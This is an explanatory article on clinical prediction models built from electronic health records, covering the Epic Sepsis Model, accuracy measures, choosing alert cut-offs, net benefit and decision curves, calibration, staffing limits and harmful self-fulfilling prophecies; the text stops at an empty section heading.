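# Risks of using prediction models trained on health records in diagnosis and treatment

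## How a model built on medical records comes to influence care

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to score their risk of having or developing a condition. Hospitals use these models to identify ward patients who are getting worse, to read scans and photographs, and to infer disease from biomarkers (measurable signs of a biological state, such as the level of creatinine in the blood or a heartbeat tracing). Developers build many of them by fitting a program to the electronic health records of past patients, whose outcomes the hospital has recorded. The program then scores new patients, and a nurse or doctor may act on the score.

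Old records are plentiful, and using them costs far less than running a clinical study. But a model trained on them also learns any peculiarities they contain.

### What a health record holds

An electronic health record is a hospital's digital file on a patient, containing diagnoses, test results, vital signs, orders, notes and billing codes. Staff type in part of the file, and bedside devices send more. General practices keep similar files, and *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* lists referral letters and billing information among their usual contents. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, write that hospitals record this information for daily bedside care, national benchmarking and payment. Researchers running a clinical trial decide in advance what to measure,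 how and when, but health records are kept without such a plan.

Gaps in a medical record are informative because a blood value exists only if somebody ordered the test, and clinicians order more tests for patients who worry them. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and found that those with severe disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest group. The timing of a test is informative too. Hospitals draw routine blood in the early morning to have results ready for the ward round, so a sample taken at another hour often means that a patient has alarming symptoms. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour of a test order predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does.

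Billing also affects what the records contain. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* describes "billing pollution" in American records, where hospitals enter more serious diagnosis codes than the case warrants to justify a costly procedure or raise the payment. Albu and colleagues point out that coders usually assign diagnosis codes after the patient has gone home, and that the codes do not show when a doctor reached the diagnosis. Some codes are for diseases that the doctor considered and then ruled out. Hospital databases also contain fictitious patients that engineers create to test new software.

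### Three families of model

Ward risk scores run in the background throughout a hospital stay. The Epic Deterioration Index, made by the American record-software company Epic Systems, uses 31 items from the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age, and recalculates its score every 15 minutes. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how one American hospital group uses the index in 11 hospitals. Patients who score below 30 are in a green band, and those who score from 30 to 59 are in a yellow one. Above 60, the software sends a message to the mobile devices of the rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient deteriorates. It sends no message if the patient is already in intensive care or is receiving comfort care, or if a similar alert went out within the past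 six hours.

Some diagnostic models use biomarkers, which are measurements of the body. The model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* follows 39 routine laboratory measures over time. Hospitals seldom take all 39 together, so the developers trained a second model to estimate the missing values. The data came only from cancer patients at a university hospital, so the predictions apply to similar patients and not to people at a routine check-up. Other diagnostic models are built on GPs' records. *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that their most common targets were dementia, asthma and chronic lung disease.

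Developers train an image-recognition model by giving a neural network a large set of pictures, each labeled with a diagnosis. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the diagnoses. Nobody specifies which features of the picture should count, so the network can pick up signs that specialists overlook, but it can also rely on irrelevant features. Some of these models also use health records. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes one for diabetic retinopathy, or retinal damage caused by diabetes, that combines photographs of the back of the eye with up to 20 years of the patient's history.

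### Sepsis and the Epic Sepsis Model

Much of the research on prediction models in hospitals concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. A program that detected sepsis a few hours before the staff did could plausibly save many lives.

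Researchers have tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic supplies with its record system, more often than any other product. Version 1, released in 2018, is a penalised regression. It calculates a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it to a score from 0 to 100. A penalty during fitting keeps the weights small, to keep the formula from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Epic fitted the model to pooled records from three health care organisations, and every hospital that installs it uses the same weights.

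The model's label, meaning the recorded outcome it was trained to predict, was less conventional. For version 1, Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. It set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work, as University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, a problem Kamran and colleagues call label leakage. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the resulting alert counts as a correct prediction even though the doctor has already acted.

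Version 2 followed in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with boosted decision trees, a long series of small yes-or-no trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that it has 66 inputs, drawn from 900 candidates. A hospital can retrain version 2 on its own patients, which version 1 did not allow.

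Both versions remain in wide use. In August 2025, nearly three years after version 2 appeared, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

### From old records to a treated patient

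Dutta and colleagues installed version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of nine hospitals. Their account shows how many decisions go into a model before clinicians see a score.

One decision is which visits to count, which determines how common the disease is among them. The test included adults who arrived through the emergency department or by direct admission, and excluded stays of less than an hour, direct psychiatric admissions and a few other groups. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Only 0.3% of those visits met the definition of sepsis, compared with 10% among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

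The label needs a definition that a computer can apply. Version 2 uses Sepsis-3, an international standard. In Wong and colleagues' version, a patient has sepsis if a clinician orders a culture of blood or another body fluid, the patient receives antibiotics within a set number of hours of that order, and a standard score of organ function worsens by at least two points around the same time. Because the first two conditions depend on what staff do, a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated is labeled as not having it, a limitation that Wong and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of definition also affects how many cases are counted. Across the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, 2.9% involved sepsis under Sepsis-3, 2.0% under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, and 1.2% under a definition based on the government's measure of hospital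 quality.

Epic had fixed the list of inputs, which includes age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications. The hospital's team next had to match each input to its local equivalent and decide how to treat blanks. Where the record gave no figure for oxygen delivery, they assumed the patient was breathing room air. They left all other blanks as they were, since boosted trees can work with missing values.

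The team trained the model on about 250,000 visits from January to May 2023 and tested it on separate visits from March to August 2024. In this silent trial, the model scored every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes, and the record system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. A silent trial tests a model on live data, with its delays and gaps, without letting the scores affect anyone's treatment.

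Mass General Brigham ran this test before deciding whether to use the model. A hospital that uses the model must choose a cut-off, and the system raises an alert when a patient's score is at or above it. Epic suggested a cut-off between 5 and 8 for version 1, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

Engineers then connect the model to the live record. As Albu and colleagues describe it, a timer or an event such as a new laboratory result triggers a request. Software gathers the patient's data, prepares them just as the developers did for training, runs the model and sends the score back to the record system. Matching the training preparation takes a good deal of work. For example, staff sometimes enter billing codes for procedures only at the end of a stay, so a model that relied on those codes in training would not have them during the stay. Data can also be missing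 at the start of a visit. Epic advises hospitals to disregard Version 2's scores in the first hour until the result of a complete blood count is available.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways a score can reach staff by how hard they are to ignore. The most common is a pop-up window that the clinician must dismiss before doing anything else. Some hospitals instead put the score on a dashboard, rank patients on a worklist, attach a ready-made set of orders or page a team. With the Epic Sepsis Model, the alert is meant to make a clinician consider starting treatment. She examines the patient and may order cultures, antibiotics and fluids, and her orders go into the record.

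### What the accuracy figures mean

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 hospital admissions, 300 involve sepsis. A model flags 60% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of the others.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 | 970 | 1,150 |
| No alert | 120 | 8,730 | 8,850 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Specificity is the share of well patients whom it does not flag, here 8,730 of 9,700, or 90%. A clinician looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition, here 180 of 1,150, or 15.7%. The model raises more than five false alerts for each true one because well patients far outnumber sick ones, so 10% of the well patients (970) is more people than 60% of the sick patients (180).

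The example is realistic. At a three-hospital system near Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 3.3% of hospitalisations and a positive predictive value of 14.5% for version 2. An alert with a value this low can still be useful. In the invented hospital, a patient's estimated chance of sepsis rises from 3% to nearly 16% after an alert. That may well justify a nurse's visit, but hardly a course of antibiotics on its own.

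Positive predictive value also depends on how sepsis is defined. Under a stricter definition, 120 of the same hospital's 10,000 patients might have sepsis, matching the 1.2% rate that Dutta and colleagues found with one of their definitions. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would produce 72 true alerts and 988 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to 6.8%.

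All of these figures depend on the cut-off. For a summary that does not, researchers usually report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In the sepsis example, the AUROC is the chance that a patient picked at random from the 300 with sepsis has a higher score than one picked at random from the 9,700 without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the diabetic retinopathy model, the AUROC was 0.881 with the health record alone and 0.988 once the developers added the photographs. That gain still needs testing in places that keep records and take photographs differently.

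The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is whether a stated risk of 20% is really 20%. If the model gives 500 patients a risk of 20%, about 100 of them should develop sepsis. If only 50 do, the model's estimate is twice the true risk for that group, yet its AUROC could still be excellent. The Epic score is not meant as a percentage. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not equal a 60% risk of sepsis, though a busy clinician could easily assume it does.

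The table also counts each admission once, whereas a model that recalculates every 15 minutes produces 480 scores for a patient who stays five days. Researchers can evaluate the model once per visit (encounter-level evaluation) or on every score (prediction-level evaluation), and a model that looks good in the first kind of evaluation can look much worse in the second.

### Where harm can enter

Something can go wrong at nearly every step between the old record and the new patient:

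- The record may reflect whom staff test, and what they bill for, more than how ill the patient is, in which case the model will predict the habits of the staff.
- The label can leave out the very patients who most need finding, since sepsis that nobody noticed enters the training data as good health.
- An image model can rest on a shortcut, such as the type of scanner, that goes along with the disease in the training pictures without reflecting the disease itself.
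- A hospital with different patients, machines or routines may get much poorer predictions than the developer did.
- A low cut-off sends staff to hundreds of patients who are well, and a high one leaves sick patients unflagged.
- Alerts may come after the clinician has already acted, or so often that she stops reading them.
- Clinicians sometimes follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.
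- Successful treatment can prevent the outcome that the model predicted, so that a useful alert looks like a false one in the data that people later use to judge or retrain the model.
- Patients, tests and treatments change over the years, and if nobody is checking, a model can go on issuing scores long after they have stopped being accurate.

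## The mathematics of choosing a cut-off

A hospital can catch more sick patients with the same model by lowering the cut-off, at the price of more false alerts. In the invented hospital, where 300 of 10,000 admissions involve sepsis, a lower cut-off might change the figures like this:

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 75% |
| True alerts | 180 | 240 |
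| False alerts | 970 | 2,425 |
| Missed cases | 120 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.7% | 9.0% |

The lower cut-off finds 60 more cases and produces 1,455 more false alerts, or about 24 for each extra case. Whether the extra cases justify the extra false alerts depends on what staff do after an alert, how much that harms a patient without sepsis, and how much it helps a patient with it. Nobody can work this out from the patients' records. Every cut-off implies a judgement about how many false alerts are acceptable to find one more case, even if the people who chose it had no number in mind.

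### From harms to a threshold probability

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who does not. If the patient's risk is r, treatment brings an average gain of r × B and an average loss of (1 − r) × H. The loss is larger at low risks and the gain is larger at high ones. They are equal when the risk is

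p = H / (H + B)

The threshold probability, p, is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. It satisfies p/(1 − p) = H/B, where H is the harm of a needless treatment and B is the benefit of a necessary one. A doctor who chooses a threshold therefore also sets how many needless treatments she will accept for each necessary one. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so she accepts up to nine.

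In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) work through an example with ADNEX, a model that uses ultrasound findings, age and a blood marker to estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. They estimate this at 95% for missed cancers and 15% for detected ones, so B is 80. Operating on a benign tumour causes serious complications in about 5% of patients, so H is 5. The threshold probability is 5/85, or about 6%, which means accepting 16 needless operations to find one cancer.

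Clinicians and official bodies disagree about where to set the threshold. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report that clinicians from several countries proposed threshold probabilities for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts 19 needless operations per cancer, while one who uses 40% accepts 1.5. Wynants and colleagues point out that in 2013 American heart associations lowered the risk at which they advise preventive treatment, and that a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised it.

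The threshold probability also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug against heart attacks that causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, its benefit equals its harm for patients with a 10% risk, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it prevents one in five, the two are equal at a 5% risk. By the same reasoning, a hospital can use a low threshold probability for sepsis alerts if staff respond with a nurse's visit, which does little harm, but should use a higher one if they respond with antibiotics.

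### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used this trade-off to score whole models. They wanted a method that took account of clinical consequences but needed only the data set on which researchers had tested the model. Their measure, net benefit, counts the true positives (TP) and subtracts the false positives (FP) after converting them to the same unit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

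Here n is the number of patients, and p/(1 − p) is the weight given to a false alert relative to a caught case. At a threshold probability of 2%, this weight is 1/49, so 49 false alerts cancel out one caught case. The higher cut-off has a net benefit of 0.0180 − 0.0970/49, or 0.0160, and the lower one has 0.0240 − 0.2425/49, or 0.0191. A net benefit of 0.0191 is as good as finding 191 cases in 10,000 admissions without any false alerts.

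At 5%, only 19 false alerts offset the benefit of finding one case, and the higher cut-off has the higher net benefit. The table also includes assessing every patient regardless of the model. Assessing nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold probability | False alerts that cancel one case | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off | Assess everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.0175 | 0.0228 | 0.0251 |
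| 2% | 49 | 0.0160 | 0.0191 | 0.0102 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0129 | 0.0112 | −0.0211 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0072 | −0.0029 | −0.0778 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.0063 | −0.0366 | −0.2125 |

Hoessly (2026) derives two rules that explain the pattern in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*. Using a model is better than assessing nobody exactly when its positive predictive value is above the threshold probability. At the higher cut-off, the positive predictive value is 15.7%, so a hospital with a threshold probability of 20% would do better to ignore the alerts. Using a model is better than assessing everybody exactly when the disease rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold probability. At the lower cut-off, 60 of the 7,335 unflagged patients (0.8%) have sepsis, so a hospital with a threshold probability of 0.5% should assess everyone.

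The two cut-offs are equally good at a threshold probability of about 4%, because 60 of the 1,515 patients added by lowering the cut-off, or 4.0%, have sepsis. A hospital should therefore keep lowering the cut-off as long as the added patients have a risk above its threshold probability. The overall positive predictive value can be misleading. It is 9.0% at the lower cut-off, so a committee with a threshold probability of 5% might accept that cut-off, even though the added patients' average risk is too low to justify the visit.

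### Decision curves and their critics

Few committees can name an exact threshold probability, so researchers calculate net benefit across a range of them and plot the result as a decision curve. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, show how a urologist might choose the range for prostate biopsy. He would normally do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, so his threshold probability is about 10%. He thinks nobody with a risk below 5% should have a biopsy, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and he doubts many patients would refuse one if their risk were above 20%. The curve therefore runs from 5% to 20%.

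In their example, 25 of 100 men with a raised result on the standard blood test have high-grade cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of those with cancer. At a threshold probability of 10%, biopsying only the men with a positive marker has a net benefit of 16.4%, slightly less than the 16.7% for biopsying all of them. Above a threshold of about 11%, using the marker has the higher net benefit. The marker therefore helps only those who are fairly reluctant to do a biopsy, which can't be determined from its sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% alone.

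Critics object that the threshold probability is subjective. Vickers and colleagues agree, but reply that disagreement about the threshold does not affect the choice of model if one model has the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range. In their 2019 guide, they add that a doctor who cannot say whether a 40% risk is high or low cannot use a prediction. They also warn against reading the best cut-off from the curve. Even if a model does well between 30% and 40%, patients should not necessarily be treated when their risk exceeds 30%. The harms determine the threshold probability, and the curve shows whether the model is useful at that threshold.

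A more serious problem is that a decision curve can leave out the harm that matters most. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* presents a model for predicting death in hospital among neurocritical care patients. The model did better than both default strategies on its decision curve, yet nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge. Such errors matter little if doctors respond by watching the patient more closely, but they could be fatal if doctors withdraw life support. The paper warns against using the cut-off for that purpose. Hoessly argues more generally that net benefit becomes arbitrary when nobody has tied the threshold probability to the harms and benefits of a specific action.

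Methodologists also disagree about how to treat sampling uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should take the option with the higher expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as someone hurrying home should take the bus route with the shorter average time. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, because net benefit varies from sample to sample. Unlike a passenger switching bus routes, a hospital must pay to install a model, so it has good reason to want a large sample first.

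### The same cut-off where disease is rarer

Suppose two hospitals use the same model, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. In the first, 7% of patients are sick, so 10,000 admissions produce 420 true alerts and 930 false ones, and the positive predictive value is 31%. In the second, 2% are sick, so the same number of admissions produces 120 true alerts and 980 false ones, and the positive predictive value is 11%. If both hospitals have a threshold probability of 20%, acting on the alerts is worthwhile in the first hospital but does more harm than good in the second.

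This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but they seldom do. In the silent trial at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues tested how well each score predicted Sepsis-3 within the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to very sick patients being similar to one another, since many already have abnormal vital signs or failing organs. The higher prevalence of sepsis among sicker patients raises the positive predictive value, but these patients are also harder to rank by risk.

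### Rules that leave the harms out

Many researchers use a formula to choose the cut-off. A popular method is to pick the cut-off with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the invented hospital, the index is 0.50 at the higher cut-off and 0.55 at the lower one, so this method gives the lower one, whether an alert leads to a nurse's visit or to major surgery.

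Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that Youden's index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable only when half the patients are sick, though Youden wrote in 1950 that it treats them equally. The index gives equal weight to the false-positive and false-negative rates, so one missed patient counts as much as (1 − prevalence)/prevalence false alerts. That is 32 false alerts when 3% of patients have sepsis, and 82 when a stricter definition reduces the figure to 1.2%. A hospital that uses the index to choose its cut-off is in effect using the prevalence as its threshold probability. The index also implies that missing lung cancer matters less in men than in women because more men have it, a view Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist holding.

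Smits objects to using the index by default, but he does not reject it outright. In screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, it may be right to weight missed cases heavily.

Choosing the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest patients has a similar flaw, because it treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. In Wynants and colleagues' data on ADNEX, that rule gives a cut-off of 31%, at which the model misses 12% of cancers. At the 6% cut-off they derived from the harms, it misses 2%, but many more women with benign tumours are sent to surgery. Wynants and colleagues add that a cut-off chosen to suit one data set is likely to differ in the next, especially if the data set is small.

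Some machine-learning researchers choose the cut-off that maximises the F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that ignores patients the model correctly does not flag. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU (2026)* reports the result of this approach for an intensive care model where 2.8% of cases involved deterioration. The chosen cut-off produced only about three false alerts for each true one, but it caught just 26.6% of the deteriorations. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their tests. It can be higher for a model with wrong probabilities than for one with correct probabilities, and it mixes accuracy with usefulness without properly accounting for the consequences of errors.

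A hospital may instead set a minimum sensitivity, such as requiring the model to find 80% of cases, but this puts no limit on the work involved. In the invented hospital, raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% adds 24 false alerts for each extra case found. If only 1.2% of patients had sepsis, and each cut-off kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would add 62. The cut-off needed to reach a given sensitivity also varies from place to place, as it did across four health systems.

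The supplier's default cut-off is the easiest choice, but unless the hospital checks it, it reflects the prevalence and calibration in other patients and someone else's view of the harms. According to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, guideline writers also prefer memorable numbers, and patients who fall between the round number and the best cut-off face an extra risk.

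### One sepsis model judged against three definitions

In Dutta and colleagues' silent trial of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, the AUROC depended on the definition of sepsis. Across the 198,494 visits, it was 0.94 under the definition based on the government's quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the definition they had used to train the model), and 0.85 under the surveillance definition.

For Sepsis-3, Youden's method gave 9 as the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. At that score the model caught 82.4% of cases, with a positive predictive value of 11.4%, so staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours. The model flagged 21.2% of all visits, or about 42,000 in five and a half months, which is about 250 a day across the nine hospitals.

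The corresponding positive predictive values were 6.8% for the quality-measure definition and 5.9% for the surveillance definition. The definition with the best AUROC thus had a much lower share of true alerts than Sepsis-3, the opposite of what a hospital would have expected from comparing only the AUROCs. The main reason is prevalence, since fewer than half as many visits met the quality-measure definition as met Sepsis-3.

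When Dutta and colleagues applied the same method to patients admitted from the emergency department, the best cut-off rose from 9 to 18. The positive predictive value improved to 19.5%, but sensitivity fell to 69.4%. Smits's formula helps to explain the change. Youden's index gives one missed case the same weight as 33 false alerts across all visits, but only nine among the patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis. The weight fell because sepsis was more common in this group, not because anyone at the hospital had decided that a missed case mattered less.

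Dutta and colleagues also drew decision curves. The model had a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alerts are given little weight. This supports using the score to prompt a quick check of the patient, but not giving antibiotics based on the score alone. They warn of overtreatment if hospitals rely on the score with a cut-off low enough to catch most cases.

### When a score is not a risk

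With a well-calibrated model, a hospital can use the threshold probability itself as the cut-off. If it wants to treat everyone with a risk of at least 10%, it treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%.

Miscalibration breaks this link. If the model's estimates are twice too high, a 10% cut-off selects patients whose real risk is 5%. Hoessly shows that with enough of these patients, the positive predictive value falls below the threshold probability, and using the model does more harm than treating nobody. If the estimates are too low, patients who need treatment fall below the cut-off, and treating everybody may be better. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and did worse than a biopsy for every man at raised risk. The AUROC does not measure calibration. Dividing every prediction by ten would leave it unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk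 of cancer would be told that his risk was 4% and might well decline the biopsy.

Miscalibration does not always make a model harmful. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women and found 23% more cancers than it had predicted. The model still had a higher net benefit than either default strategy at every threshold probability from 5% to 40%. But when the harms of wrong decisions implied a threshold probability of 10%, the cut-off with the lowest expected harm was 6%, as expected for a model that underestimates risk. Recalibrating the model to local data brought its estimates closer to the observed risks, though this kind of recalibration cannot improve the AUROC.

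The Epic score is not a percentage risk, and at Mass General Brigham its positive predictive value never rose above 50% at any cut-off. For Sepsis-3, predicted and observed risk differed by an average of about five percentage points, which is more than the 2.9% of visits that involved sepsis. Part of the gap may come from judging each visit by its highest score, since the highest of several hundred scores will often be a chance peak.

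A hospital that wants to act at a 5% risk has to find out from its own recent patients which score corresponds to 5%, because another hospital's conversion may not work. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared surgical patients from six centres in the United States, Europe and Japan. A model's calibration was worse at centres whose patients differed more from those it was built on. Models from centres with similar outcomes also did better on decision curves.

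### Cut-offs set by staff capacity

The usual calculation of net benefit assumes that staff respond to every alert. Suppose the team in the invented hospital can assess only 1,500 patients. At the higher cut-off, it can see all 1,150 flagged patients and find 180 cases. The lower cut-off flags 2,665 patients, and if the team sees 1,500 of them in no particular order, it will find about 135 cases. The lower cut-off had the greater net benefit at a threshold probability of 2%, but this team would find fewer cases with it and make more unnecessary visits. Staff may also respond less carefully when alerts are frequent.

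There is a case for choosing a cut-off that produces only as many alerts as staff can handle. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) describes how to calculate the net benefit that a hospital can achieve with limited resources, such as three free intensive care beds. Hospitals can do this calculation before they use a model, and may find a remedy other than changing the cut-off. In one of the paper's examples, the hospital converts surgical beds for patients at very high risk and recovers some of the benefit lost to limited resources.

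Matching the number of alerts to capacity can go wrong. In an example from *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking for a service, and an alert raises that chance to 60%. If there are 40 places, the best policy is to flag the 60 people at highest risk, which produces 36 requests from those flagged and four from the rest. If there are only ten places, a strict matching rule would flag nobody, because ten people would ask without an alert. It is better to flag the 30 people at highest risk. Requests then exceed places, but most come from people at high risk, so choosing at random among everyone who asks serves more of the people who need the service.

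Chan and colleagues also simulated sepsis alerts with data from eight New York hospitals. Commonly used cut-offs lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best cut-off achieved, and a model with an AUROC of 0.806 could outperform one with 0.826 by as much as 22.8%. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how staff respond. Chan and colleagues also define benefit as the number of sick patients who receive the service, so a false alert does harm only by taking up a place. That definition suits a nurse's visit better than a course of antibiotics, which can harm a patient even when there are enough staff to treat everyone.

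Decision theorists reply that the threshold probability determines which actions are worth taking, even when capacity limits what a hospital can do. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden (2026)*, which tests warnings of low blood pressure during surgery, makes this distinction. It limits false alerts but describes the limit as an operational constraint, not a net benefit analysis, because nobody had weighed the harms of missed and needless warnings.

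Limited capacity can still count as a harm in the calculation. Wynants and colleagues observe that where waiting lists are long, a false positive delays treatment for someone who needs it, which increases H and raises the threshold probability. But if the team runs out of time while patients above the threshold probability are still waiting, the hospital has too few staff. Raising the cut-off until the team can handle every alert would remove those patients from the list even though they are just as ill.

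## Theory and simulation of what happens when predictions guide treatment

Net benefit counts every sick patient a model flags as a gain, which assumes that acting on the flag helps. Old records cannot confirm this assumption because they hold the outcomes of patients whom doctors treated in the usual way. A model trained on them predicts what will happen if doctors keep treating patients that way. Once doctors use the score to decide whom to treat, treatment changes and the predictions may no longer hold.

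Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 60% risk of dying. If doctors treated all the earlier patients who resembled her, the figure means that 60% of them died despite treatment. A doctor deciding whether to treat her also needs to know her risk without treatment, because the difference between the two risks is the effect of the treatment. A model can predict the first risk perfectly and contain no information about the second. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction methods, warns that accuracy under past treatment decisions does not guarantee sound advice about different ones.

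### A harmful model that looks more accurate

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors treat 200 patients with the same serious disease. 100 patients carry a marker, and 60 of them die. Among the other 100, 20 die. The doctors conclude that treating carriers is futile and stop treating them. Of the next 100 carriers, 80 die, while the death rate for everyone else stays the same.

| | Everyone treated | Carriers untreated |
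|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 carriers | 60 | 80 |
| Deaths among 100 others | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity of the marker | 60/80 = 75% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Specificity of the marker | 80/120 = 67% | 80/100 = 80% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove in a 2023 preprint that the AUROC of a yes-or-no marker is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. In this example, the AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.80 while 20 more people die. The treatment had been saving one carrier in five, but the doctors saw only that most carriers died despite it.

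*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when a prediction model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful. A model is self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those predicted to live at least six months. The prediction is based on how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the people it was helping. Doctors already use some scores to decide whom not to treat, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare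 patients with a poor outlook a treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

The proof covers a simplified case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model is introduced, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cut-off. If this reserves treatment for patients with a good outlook, and the treatment helps patients with good and poor outlooks alike, the AUROC always rises. When everyone used to be treated, this rise accompanies harm, because patients with a poor outlook lose a treatment that helps them. The AUROC also rises if no one was treated before, but in that case the change is beneficial because patients with a good outlook now do better.

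The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy on the old records, so a high AUROC offers no protection, even if researchers confirmed it at other hospitals.

When doctors treat the patients at highest risk, as they do after a sepsis alert, a self-fulfilling prophecy can be harmful only if the treatment hurts some of those patients. This is less likely, since most approved treatments have helped on average in trials, but a treatment that helps on average can still harm a subgroup. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also varied the size of the treatment effect, and how much it differed between the two groups, in a numerical experiment. Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies appeared even when neither value was extreme, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The experiment used no patient data, so it doesn't show how often hospitals have deployed such a model.

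### A useful model that looks less accurate

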